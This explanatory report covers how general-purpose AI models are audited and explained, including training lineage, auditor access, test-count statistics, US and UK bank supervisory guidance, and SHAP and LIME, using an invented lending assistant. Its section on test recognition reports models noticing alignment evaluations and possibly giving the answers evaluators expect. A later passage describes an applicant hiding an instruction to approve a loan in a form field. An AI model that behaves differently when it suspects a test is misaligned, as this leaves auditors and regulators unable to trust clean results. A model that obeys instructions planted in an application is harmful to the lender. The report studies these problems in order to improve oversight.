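# Auditing general-purpose AI models: why they are opaque, and what explanations must show about how they were trained, adapted and deployed

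## From training data to a deployed product: what an auditor has to examine

In an AI audit, someone other than the system's builder checks it against stated claims or requirements. A bank supervisor may want to know whether a lending model treats applicants lawfully, or a hospital whether a diagnostic tool is as accurate as its seller promised. For years, auditors mostly examined systems that did one job each. Many of the products that banks, hospitals and public agencies now buy run on large language models, which can do many jobs and often pass through several companies before anyone relies on them.

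The older kind of model is task-specific, meaning it produces one kind of output for one defined use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how such models are made. Developers collect inputs paired with known answers, such as past borrowers marked as having repaid or defaulted. They then fit a model that reproduces those answers, hoping it will also predict well for new borrowers.

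A general-purpose model has no such single task. Its developer trains it on broad data, and other people then adapt it to many uses. The usual training method is self-supervision, in which the software hides a word in a passage or cuts the passage short, and the model has to predict what is missing. Nobody has to label the data because the text already contains the answers. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, coined the name "foundation model" for such models. They considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it didn't convey that the model is unfinished and serves as a base for others to build on. They also warned that every adapted model inherits the flaws of its base.

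Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a general-purpose model for one job does not make it task-specific, because it still relies on the internal representation of language produced by its original training. They add, importantly for auditors, that whoever fine-tunes the model may not know how the developer built it, and the developer may not know what the fine-tuning is for.

### The stages of a language model's life

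A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Everything companies do to a model changes either the weights or the system around them.

Developers begin by gathering text from across the internet, filtering out harmful material and removing duplicates. During pretraining, the training software compares the model's prediction with the word that came next and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it and many more build on the results. A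 developer could keep records from this stage, including a list of sources with the filters applied to each, the training code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A customer cannot simply read that history from the finished weights.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images or well-written answers to questions. The original developer does it first. A customer may then do it again with its own examples, either on downloaded weights or through a service that the developer hosts. An auditor should get the examples and the exact version of the parent model from whoever ran the training.

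Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it uses scores to do so. The model produces answers, people rate them or a program checks them (for example, whether a sum is correct or code runs), and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. These scores can affect behavior as subtle as when a model hedges its advice. A developer could keep the raters' instructions, their ratings and the checking programs.

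In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, fine-tuned smaller models on the reasoning its large R1 model wrote out. The student needs only the teacher's text, so its weights need not resemble the teacher's. For an auditor, the useful records are the teacher's name and version and the questions and answers the student trained on.

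Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same design without any training, in the simplest case by averaging the matching weights. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. That shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to about 35, but the rounding alters the model slightly. The developer, a vendor or a company that only hosts the model can take either step. A short note would be enough to record which models were merged and in what proportions, or which rounding method was used, along with test results from before and after.

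A model's behaviour can change in deployment even though its weights stay fixed. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the software places before each user's message. It may also connect the model to tools, such as a calculator or a customer database, and to a collection of documents, from which the software retrieves relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Sampling settings control how much chance enters the choice of each word, so the same question can produce different answers. All of these, together with the model version, make up the configuration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A deployer could log every exchange along with the configuration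 in use at the time.

Developers usually keep updating their models after deployment, often by fine-tuning them further. A system's lineage is its whole history, from training data through parent models and adaptations to the configuration in use.

### A constructed example: the lending assistant

In this invented example, a bank wants software that reads small-business loan applications and recommends approval, refusal or a closer look. It buys a lending assistant from a vendor that has never trained a model from scratch. The vendor fine-tuned another company's general-purpose model on several thousand past loan files, using that company's servers. The bank adds a system prompt that states how much risk it will accept, and connects its lending policy as a document the assistant can retrieve.

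In March the assistant recommends refusing a bakery's loan application, and a loan officer follows the recommendation. In June the developer updates the model, and the vendor repeats its fine-tuning on the new version, but the product keeps its name. In September the bakery's owner complains to the regulator, who wants to know what produced the refusal.

| Party | What it did | What it could show an auditor | What it may not know |
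|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Pretraining, reinforcement learning, the June update | Training data and code, the old weights and the new | What was in the bank's policy, or how officers use the recommendations |
| Vendor | Fine-tuning, before and after June | The loan files and its training settings | What the developer trained on, or what the update changed |
| Bank | System prompt, documents, the final decision | Prompts, policy versions, logs from March | How anyone upstream trained the model |

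If the regulator tests the assistant in September, it will be testing a different model from the one that processed the bakery's application. The bank has to answer the complaint but knows the least about the model's weights.

### What an audit is, and what the auditor gets to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The aim is assurance that the claims are accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both. An audit combines verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as the vendor's statement about which model version it fine-tuned, with evaluation, which measures a property, such as how often the assistant recommends refusing loans to sound businesses. An auditor of the lending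 assistant would need both, since a low error rate is weak evidence about the assistant if the vendor measured it on a different version.

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, notes that the literature also covers audits by a company's own staff. The value of these audits depends on how much power and independence the staff's unit has, and he considers a product team's checks on its own work closer to "evaluation" or "assurance". He also distinguishes audits of the model itself from audits of the application around it and of the governance behind it. For systems like the bank's, he says, auditors may need access to several companies at once. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on. They add that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

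What an auditor can establish depends heavily on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. In the bakery's case, the auditor could resubmit the application with one detail changed, such as the postcode, and see whether the recommendation changes. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) includes in white-box access the ability to fine-tune the model, which can reveal dormant capabilities that ordinary questions miss. For developers who fear leaks, the paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy the weights.

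Neither kind of access shows an auditor how the model was made. That requires training records, meaning the data, code, documentation, settings and the developer's internal test results. Casper and colleagues call access to these records and to information about deployment "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) instead counts source code and training procedure as part of white-box access, but both papers agree that white-box access does not normally include the training data. A vendor who offers a regulator "full access to the model" may therefore be offering no information about the data used to train it.

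An auditor may need more than one of these kinds of access, because each allows checks that another does not. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, an auditor with white-box access alone cannot examine the dataset, and an auditor with only records cannot run any tests on the model. Cen and Alur suggest that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, but ranking access this way is a little misleading for an audit. The regulator with the vendor's loan files might find that they contain hardly any approved bakeries, but would still have to query the March version to learn whether that gap affected its recommendations. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for any audit because outputs are evidence about the particular system under examination, while documents describe what the company meant to build.

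### Explainability, interpretability and three kinds of opacity

Two words recur in every discussion of what an audit should deliver. Explainability is how far a human can get the reasons for a model's output. Interpretability is how far a human can understand the internal computation that produced it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), uses the words this way and offers a house-price formula as an interpretable model:

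Price = 100,000 + (50 × square metres) + (10,000 × rooms) + (30,000 × postal code score)

For a home of 80 square metres with three rooms and a postal code score of 2, the formula gives 100,000 + 4,000 + 30,000 + 60,000 = 194,000. Anyone can see that location adds fifteen times as much as floor area, and could object to this. The EDPS contrasts this formula with a neural network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Nobody can read the network's workings in the same way, but a separate tool can produce a heat map of the regions that seem to have influenced the diagnosis. The map makes the output explainable to some degree, though it may not show the true causes of the diagnosis. The model itself remains uninterpretable.

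The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nearly swaps the meanings of explainability and interpretability. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from a risk framework now under revision, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, or "how" it reached a decision, while interpretability concerns the meaning of its output, or "why". The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and use explainability as an umbrella term. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) found no commonly agreed definition among financial authorities. US agencies focus on how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, while Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority focuses on how far people can understand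 a model's workings in non-technical terms. If the vendor's contract promises the bank only "an explainable system", it is therefore unclear what the vendor must provide.

The word "explanation" is also ambiguous. Under ISO/IEC's draft specification, an explanation can express either a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision whether or not they affected it. The bakery's owner presumably wants the rationale. A letter saying that the firm's cash reserves fell below the bank's threshold could be a sound justification and still omit what caused the recommendation.

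People call a model a "black box" for at least three reasons, which need largely different remedies. The computation may be too hard to understand, the developer may be withholding information, or nobody may have kept the relevant records. ISO/IEC call the first kind of system an "opaque box", meaning that it lacks intrinsic interpretability, and the second a "closed box", meaning that outsiders can see only its outputs. The house-price formula is simple, but it would be a closed box if it ran on a company's server where customers could not read it. A language model whose weights anyone can download is open but still opaque.

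Interpretability research can help only where the computation is hard to understand. When developers withhold information, the remedies are law, contracts and secure access. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this information is legitimately confidential, and propose showing it to auditors under nondisclosure agreements instead of publishing it.

Missing records are the least discussed of the three and in some ways the worst. Suppose the bank logged the assistant's recommendation in March but not the passages of lending policy that the software retrieved that day, which would have added only a few lines to the log. If the bank has since overwritten the policy, a court cannot obtain those passages from it, and even someone who understood the model's weights perfectly could not tell which paragraphs the software had included with the bakery's accounts.

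## Why audits designed for single-purpose models fail on general-purpose ones

Credit-scoring models are among the easiest AI systems to audit. For example, a hypothetical bank might use a model to predict whether a personal borrower will default within two years. The model's inputs are twenty fields from the application form, such as income, existing debts and recent missed payments, and each field has a known range. Its output is a single probability of default, and the bank rejects applicants who score above a threshold.

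The auditor asks the bank for 10,000 past loans that the developer kept out of the training data. The bank already knows that 800 of these borrowers defaulted and 9,200 repaid, so the auditor can check the model's predictions against what happened. The model flags 1,400 borrowers as likely to default. Of those, 560 did default, so the model caught 70% of the defaulters. The other 840 repaid, so a bank relying on the model would have turned away 9.1% of the borrowers who repaid.

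Next the auditor splits the good borrowers by ethnic group. In the larger group the model wrongly flagged 520 of 6,500 people, or 8.0%. In the smaller group it wrongly flagged 320 of 2,700, or 11.9%. With this many loans, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The regulator can present this finding to the bank, and the bank can check it by rerunning the same files, without anyone needing to know how the model computes its probabilities.

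The bank has no repayment record for people it refused, so the held-out loans cover only the kind of applicant it accepted in the past. The auditor can state this well-known limit of the audit exactly, and a regulator can allow for it.

### What the credit-scoring audit takes for granted

Wang and colleagues argue that audits like this one work because the developer built the model for a single task. The evaluation is targeted because the model's purpose determines what to measure, and well scoped because the evaluator can define the inputs the model will receive. It is also reproducible, so another evaluator with the same files and metrics should get the same numbers. They argue that evaluations of general-purpose models have none of these properties.

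First, a general-purpose model has no training target specific to the task being audited. A language model is trained to predict the next word, and an auditor can learn very little from its success at this about how it will perform in lending. Evaluators therefore measure broad capabilities such as reasoning, usually with sets of multiple-choice or yes/no questions. Wang and colleagues consider the link between these scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". The lending assistant from the earlier example might pass an accountancy exam and still misjudge a bakery whose income peaks every December.

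The bank could supply its own target for the assistant's recommendations by checking whether the recommended businesses go on to repay their loans. But the assistant also writes a paragraph of reasons for each recommendation, and the bank has no correct paragraph to compare it with.

Scope is harder to recover. The credit-scoring model accepts only twenty fields, while the assistant accepts business plans, bank statements and covering letters in any wording. A loan officer can also ask it to draft a refusal letter or summarise a new tax rule, which nobody had in mind when the bank bought it. The developer is further from these uses and can foresee even less. Wang and colleagues call it a "framing trap" when an evaluation leaves out the people and institutions around a system, and they think evaluators can hardly avoid it when they test a general-purpose model by itself. Their example is California's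 vetoed bill S.B. 1047, which would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm, although much of that depends on what other people later do with the model.

Audit results are harder to reproduce when they depend on choices made after the original training. Two auditors could test the same developer's model, one with the bank's system prompt and one without, and correctly report different refusal rates. Even one auditor may get two answers to the same question because of sampling. Reproducibility is the easiest of the losses to repair, because the auditor can record the whole configuration, run each case many times and report the spread. But someone also has to keep the old version of the model available, and in the bakery's case the developer had replaced it by June.

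Lawmakers sometimes apply assumptions about single-purpose models to general-purpose ones without noticing. Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill, HB 60, which defines AI to include systems that generate content and would require disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender can list the twenty fields of a credit-scoring model, but no such list exists for a paragraph written by a language model. Legislators who instead write rules specifically for general-purpose models have little to base them on except technical properties like size and computing power. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules broad but shallow, because those properties are poor proxies for harm in any particular use.

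### How many tests would be enough

An auditor can quantify the loss of scope. If a model fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the auditor finds the largest p that would still give such a run a 5% chance, the conventional threshold for plausibility. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for small p, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

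If a model passes all 3,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Running 3,000 tests is manageable for one task. But a model with 200 uses in 10 languages has 2,000 combinations of use and language, and the auditor needs a separate set of 3,000 passed tests for each.

| What the auditor wants to keep below 0.1% | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Failures in one use and one language, after a clean run | 3,000 |
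| The same, if one test fails | about 4,750 |
| Failures in each of 2,000 combinations, taken one at a time | 6 million |
| Failures in all 2,000 at once, with 95% confidence in the whole set | about 21 million |

The last row is higher because a 5% risk of error for each combination adds up across all 2,000. If every combination failed at a rate of 0.1%, about 100 of them would still pass all 3,000 tests. To limit the risk for the whole set to 5%, the auditor has to allow a far smaller risk for each combination, which takes about 10,600 tests per combination.

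Spreading 3,000 tests at random over all the combinations can miss one on which the model always fails. Each combination gets one and a half tests on average, and about 450 get none. If all the combinations are equally common in real use, a run with no failures does bound the average failure rate at 0.1%. But failing every time on, say, insolvency questions in Polish would add only 0.05 percentage points to that average.

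A computer can easily run six million tests, but a person marking the answers at one minute each would need 100,000 hours, or about fifty working years. The auditor can have another model mark them instead, but that model's mistakes affect the bound. If it misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

All of these figures also assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the auditor tests only neatly typed applications, but 10% of the applications the assistant will see are blurry scans, on which it fails 5% of the time. Its failure rate on typed applications could be as high as the 0.1% bound the auditor reported, which would make its overall failure rate 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, almost six times that bound. The tests also have to be independent, and 3,000 rewordings of the same application are closer to one test than to 3,000.

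A bank that has one use for the model could fairly argue that it needs no assurance about the other 199. This is a good argument for auditing the bank's product instead of the developer's model. However, the bank might still be unable to pass an ordinary audit.

### Bank supervisors' guidance, and the models it leaves out

US bank supervisors issued broad guidance on checking models in 2011. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it, together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), excludes generative AI in a footnote, so it does not cover the lending assistant. Applying it to the assistant is still useful, because it sets out much of what a bank would normally do to check a model.

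It begins with conceptual soundness, which means that the people validating a model assess and document its design, including its assumptions and the choice of data. For the credit-scoring model, they would explain why the developer chose those twenty fields and loans from those years. The original developer made most of the equivalent choices for the assistant, without small-business lending in mind. The agencies accept that studying a model's theory is sometimes impractical, and they mention interpretability measures and comparison with other models as alternatives. The bank could at least run the same applications through the assistant and an ordinary scorecard and examine where they disagree, although a disagreement wouldn't show which of the two is wrong.

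Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. A loan that the bank granted in March may take a year or two to go bad, but the vendor replaced the assistant's model in June, so the bank will have stopped using the March version before it can judge that version by its results. The bank could instead run finished loans through the current version. But if that version was trained on recent internet text, the text may have included news that a particular company went bankrupt, in which case the model's output would draw partly on the outcome it is supposed to predict. The auditor would have to remove names, dates and other identifying details, and the test files would then differ from real ones.

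With ongoing monitoring, a bank checks that a model still performs well as conditions change. The agencies list changes in products, clients, data and markets, all of which occur around a model that stays the same. The assistant's model also changes, so its monitors would first have to establish which version they were monitoring.

The agencies accept that a bank may never receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but hold that the same principles apply. Sound practice includes understanding the vendor model's design and development data. A company that sells credit scores can describe its data to a bank under a confidentiality agreement, but the assistant's vendor can describe only its own loan files, not the developer's data.

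A British survey suggests that this kind of ignorance is common. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, while 34% reported a complete one. Firms attributed the difference largely to third-party models. These are the firms' own assessments. Foundation models accounted for only 17% of reported uses, so the survey mostly covers simpler systems, and firms probably understand language models less well.

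The agencies said they excluded generative AI and "agentic" AI (systems that take actions with some independence) because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They left banks to choose suitable controls under the banks' existing risk management. Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 is not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that accompanied the guidance, withdrew the OCC's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models. It announced that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future". They had not issued it by mid-June, according to the security company DefenseStorm (2026), and there was no public sign of it by early December.

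American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argued that the agencies were right to stop applying a framework that didn't fit language models, but that having nothing in its place is dangerous. Without waiting for new guidance, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. In September the agencies proposed new guidance on third-party risk (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026), which could affect vendor models.

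On 4 November the OCC (2026) filled part of the gap by itself, with a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence". This is the OCC's new term for AI in general, adopted after an executive order. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and it covers credit decisions. Examiners may look for stronger controls where a failure would do more damage, however simple or sophisticated the technology. In the OCC's example, a basic program that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

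The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that a bank may adapt the scope and frequency of its checks to a system's randomness and its reliance on models that a third party keeps updating. Those are the assistant's two most difficult features to audit, so the OCC has identified the right problems. But the framework sets no enforceable standards, and a bank still cannot look up how much testing is enough.

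### When a model may recognise a test

A credit-scoring model returns the same probability for the same twenty numbers whether an auditor or a loan officer typed them in. A language model takes text as input, and that text can contain hints that it is part of an audit. For example, the applicant might be called "Test Bakery Ltd", or the customer database might return the same record for every query.

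The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance by giving it an opportunity to deceive someone. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has noticed something similar in its newer models, which can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers that evaluators expect.

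The 96% figure measures how often the model identified a possible test, not how often it changed its behaviour as a result. An auditor who cannot rule out such a change still has to discount the results, possibly by a lot. In the worst case, answers given when the model identifies a possible test reveal nothing about ordinary use. If the auditor runs 3,000 tests and the model identifies 96% of them as possible tests, only 120 remain informative. A run with no failures then bounds the failure rate at 3/120, or 2.5%, instead of 0.1%. Running more tests helps little if the model can recognise nearly all of them.

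This doubt applies mainly to good results. If the assistant recommends refusing a sound business during a test, the auditor can report a failure regardless of how the model interpreted the situation. A clean record is weaker evidence, which is a problem for regulators because companies usually submit one when they seek approval.

The problem is probably milder in lending than in the Institute's tests. Alignment evaluations often stage unusual situations, whereas a bank's auditor can replay real applications from March with the real system prompt and documents. The tools also have to behave realistically, since inconsistent responses can reveal that the situation is a test, as AIAIAI.FYI notes. But replay only covers situations that have already come up. For rare and serious ones, the auditor has to invent cases, which are the most likely to look artificial.

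### Whether the trouble is opacity or breadth

An audit of a single-purpose model can work even when nobody can read the model's weights, so unreadable weights alone don't explain these difficulties. The invented credit-scoring model could be a neural network as unreadable as any language model, and its audit would be the same. Similarly, an auditor can learn a good deal about the network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays by comparing its diagnoses with those of specialists on several thousand held-out images. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) concede that the challenges of large language models are not necessarily distinct from those of other deep-learning systems, but they think the models' generality and wide use make the challenges urgent.

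This is a strong objection to the idea that general-purpose models are hard to audit because they are black boxes. A model with a bounded task can be quite opaque and still be audited usefully. But opacity matters when a model is used in conditions the tests don't cover. Suppose the pneumonia network had learned to recognise the portable scanner that one hospital uses for its sickest patients. It would do well on held-out images from that hospital and badly elsewhere, and someone who could see what it was relying on might catch the fault before other hospitals used it. Such gaps are the exception for a narrow model, but most possible uses of a general-purpose model fall outside any set of tests, so being unable to look inside it is a much bigger problem for the auditor.

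Breadth may be the real difficulty, and the bank can't remove it by fine-tuning alone. A model that a vendor has fine-tuned on loan files can still write code or discuss a medical symptom, and the fine-tuning may have changed how it does so. Wang and colleagues still count such a model as general-purpose and think all of their points apply to it.

Restricting how a general-purpose model is used can make it easier to audit. Suppose a bank puts its AI assistant behind software that accepts only loan applications on a standard form and lets through only one of three words: approve, refuse or review. An auditor can then count errors by group on past files, much as in an audit of a credit-scoring model. But if the form has a box for the business plan, an applicant could use it to tell the assistant to approve the loan. A credit-scoring model can't follow an instruction hidden in the income field.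 The bank would also lose most of what it bought a language model for, including written reasons for decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration faces a version of the same trade-off, because it reviews medical devices for a stated intended use and must now consider some built on generative AI.

### Splitting the audit into three layers

Mökander and colleagues propose three connected audits. A governance audit examines the developer as an organisation, including its quality controls, incentives and who is responsible for what. A model audit examines the model after pretraining and before release, covering its training data, benchmark performance and limitations. An application audit examines a finished product, checks whether it complies with the law for that use and continues after launch. The results of each audit inform the others. For example, monitoring a product after launch depends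 on the developer having a plan for it, and only a governance auditor can verify that plan.

This would improve audits of the lending assistant. The application auditor would again have a target and a fairly narrow scope, because they would only examine how this product treats loan applicants. The model auditor would no longer have to foresee every use, only to find and publish weaknesses that anyone building on the model should know about. Mökander and colleagues also insist on continuous checks after deployment, so somebody should notice when an update such as the one in June changes the assistant's recommendations.

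Wang and colleagues want regulators to focus on a model's uses and their consequences, and to rely on its technical properties only in narrow circumstances. Mökander and colleagues say this sort of view rests on a false dichotomy. Some problems, such as where the training data came from, are best dealt with upstream. They argue that a developer should take reasonable precautions at the stages it controls, even if a later user causes the harm.

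Testing a model outside any particular use can reveal faults, but mostly can't establish that the model will work well in a given use. If an auditor finds that a model often misreads tables of figures, every bank that builds on it has a reason to check for that fault. A bank learns much less from a finding that the model reads tables well, because the bank's own documents, prompts and fine-tuning may change the result. A model audit is therefore a poor basis for certifying a model as safe for lending.

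Mökander and colleagues also consider developers' active collaboration necessary for the layered audits, because developers hold much of the expertise and control access. They set aside who should conduct the audits and how to make anyone act on the findings. A regulator with no power over a developer abroad might be able to audit an application very well but get nothing from the other two layers.

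The vendor's fine-tuning falls between the model audit and the application audit. The vendor changed the developer's model after release, so the original model audit covered a different set of weights. It made that change before the bank wrote its prompt, so the bank's auditor sees the vendor's work only through the finished product. Wang and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in product liability law. Under the American "component parts doctrine", the supplier of a part is generally liable only if the part was defective or the supplier took a substantial role in fitting it into the product. A court can apply that rule to a car's brake because the brake is still a separate object. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and nobody can afterwards take the system apart to see whose contribution caused what. An application auditor might well discover that the assistant refuses too many bakeries.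 To find out whether the developer, the vendor or the bank is responsible, the auditor would also need the vendor's loan files and a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning.

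## What explanations of individual outputs can and cannot establish

To answer the bakery owner's complaint, the bank has to explain one refusal. Banks already do this for credit-scoring models, usually with software that varies the inputs and shows which ones changed the output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call such methods post hoc techniques because analysts apply them after the model has produced its output. They describe SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanation. British financial firms mostly use SHAP and other measures of feature importance.

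### Three ways to explain a credit score

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a model's output among its input fields, or features. It relies on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, give the formula for the share of feature i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

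Here n is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when given only the features in the set S. The sum runs over every set that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins the set, and the first bracket weights that change so that the result is its average over all the orders in which the features could join.

Suppose a model predicts default from income and missed payments alone. When the calculation leaves a feature out, the analyst fills in a typical borrower's value. For an applicant with a low income and several missed payments, the model returns these figures:

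| Applicant's own values used | Predicted probability of default |
|---|---|
| Neither | 8% |
| Income only | 14% |
| Missed payments only | 20% |
| Both | 32% |

With two features, every weight is ½. Income's share is ½ × (14 − 8) + ½ × (32 − 20) = 9 percentage points, and the share of missed payments is ½ × (20 − 8) + ½ × (32 − 14) = 15. These shares add up to the 24-point gap between this applicant and a typical borrower, a property Naudot and colleagues call efficiency. Removing one feature at a time from the full application would instead give 12 and 18 points, which add up to 30, because the two features together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, and this method counts that extra risk twice.

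LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of one applicant's application and runs the model on each. It then fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. The formula might show that an extra £1,000 of income lowers this applicant's predicted risk by half a point, but that may not hold for someone much richer. Because LIME picks the copies at random, a second run can produce a different explanation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME.

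A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the features that would have changed the output. If the bank refuses anyone above 25%, it would have accepted this applicant if they had a typical income (20%) or a typical payment record (14%). Both statements are true, and there is no obvious way to decide whether £10,000 of income is a smaller change than two missed payments, so the bank can choose which one to put in its letter. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think counterfactuals may suit ordinary customers better than technical explanations do, but a regulator would also want to know the reason the bank left out.

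These tools can be very consistent for models that take a fixed set of input fields. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports that SHAP gave almost identical results on every run with two datasets with fixed fields, one on customers who leave a company and one on diabetes.

### What changes when the input is free text

The bakery's covering letter, business plan and bank statements aren't divided into fields, so the analyst has to decide whether a feature is a word, a sentence or a whole document. That choice affects the result, since the business plan might rank as the most important of the three documents even though no single sentence in it seems to matter much. The analyst also has no typical sentence to substitute for a missing one. Deleting "not" from "we have not missed a payment" reverses the meaning instead of withholding the information.

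Word-level explanations can also change when the model barely changes. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), researchers made ten versions of DistilBERT, a small language model, by adding slight random changes to its weights, then checked which of two neighbouring words received more credit for the output. The order flipped more than 10% of the time for 88% of the 59 pairs, and 40% of the time for "not" and "bad". Random changes to the weights are a harsh test, and when the researchers instead fine-tuned the model five times with different random seeds, 14.5% of pairs were unstable. But the lending assistant's vendor repeated its fine-tuning in June on a new parent model, which is a bigger change than a new seed.

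v(S) must also be a number. For the assistant's recommendation, the analyst can use the proportion of runs that end in refusal, but the paragraph of reasons has no obvious numerical value. Naudot and colleagues suggest scoring its sentiment or measuring how similar each new answer is to the original, but the Shapley values then explain only the sentiment or similarity. Two paragraphs about the same cash reserves could use nearly the same words and reach opposite conclusions, so a similarity score might miss the difference that matters to the owner.

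Sampling can also stop the shares from adding up to the gap. In the two-feature example, the 14% figure is added in income's share and subtracted in the share of missed payments. The two cancel out, which is why the shares add up. If the model samples its answers, the second run on the same input might return 18%. Missed payments would then get 13 points instead of 15, and the shares would add up to 22 when the gap is still 24. Naudot and colleagues prove that efficiency is not guaranteed under these conditions. Storing the first answer and reusing it makes the sum work again, but it treats one random draw as the model's fixed answer. Averaging over many runs is better but takes more computation. An application divided into ten parts has 1,024 possible sets of parts, so at 50 runs each the analyst needs 51,200 runs to explain one recommendation.

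These difficulties are smaller when the range of possible outputs is narrow. *Shapley in Context* (2026) found Shapley values reliable for explaining language models' predictions from financial text, because the values were consistent with principles that financial experts would expect. It lists the amount of computation required as a limitation. If the bank restricted its assistant to "approve", "refuse" or "review", an auditor could usefully run SHAP on the main parts of an application, but would need to check the written reasons in a different way.

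### Accepting less explanation in return for safeguards

The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, published Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' paper in September 2025 as the authors' own views. They list five limitations of explanation techniques, each of which could affect the refused borrower:

| Limitation | How it could affect a refused borrower |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy: the explanation may not represent the model's actual decision | The tool credits missed payments, but the model relied on something else |
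| Instability and sensitivity: a small change in the input can transform the explanation | Rounding the borrower's income puts a different factor first |
| Inability to generalise: the explanation may not hold for a wider population | A pattern among last year's applicants fails this year |
| No ground truth: there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete | SHAP and LIME disagree, and nobody can show which is right |
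| Misleading interpretations: a misleading explanation can look plausible | The refusal letter sounds sensible, so nobody checks it |

The last one can be deliberate. The authors cite research showing that people can manipulate a black-box model so that it produces misleading explanations.

They also reviewed guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States, where SR 26-2 has since replaced the 2011 guidance. Few of the guidelines mention explainability by name, but many imply it, since a board cannot challenge a model that it doesn't understand. Under the guidelines, firms should also rate their models by risk. Complexity and possible harm to customers raise the rating, and a higher rating brings more frequent and intensive checks. The authors find it somewhat ironic that the rules therefore require the most explanation for the models that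 are hardest to explain.

Models bought from vendors make this worse, and the guidelines differ on what to do about them. Japan's guidelines allow for cases where a firm has to validate a vendor's model on the best information available. The Emirati standards require a bank to treat any vendor model it does not fully understand as unfit for purpose, which would presumably rule out the lending assistant.

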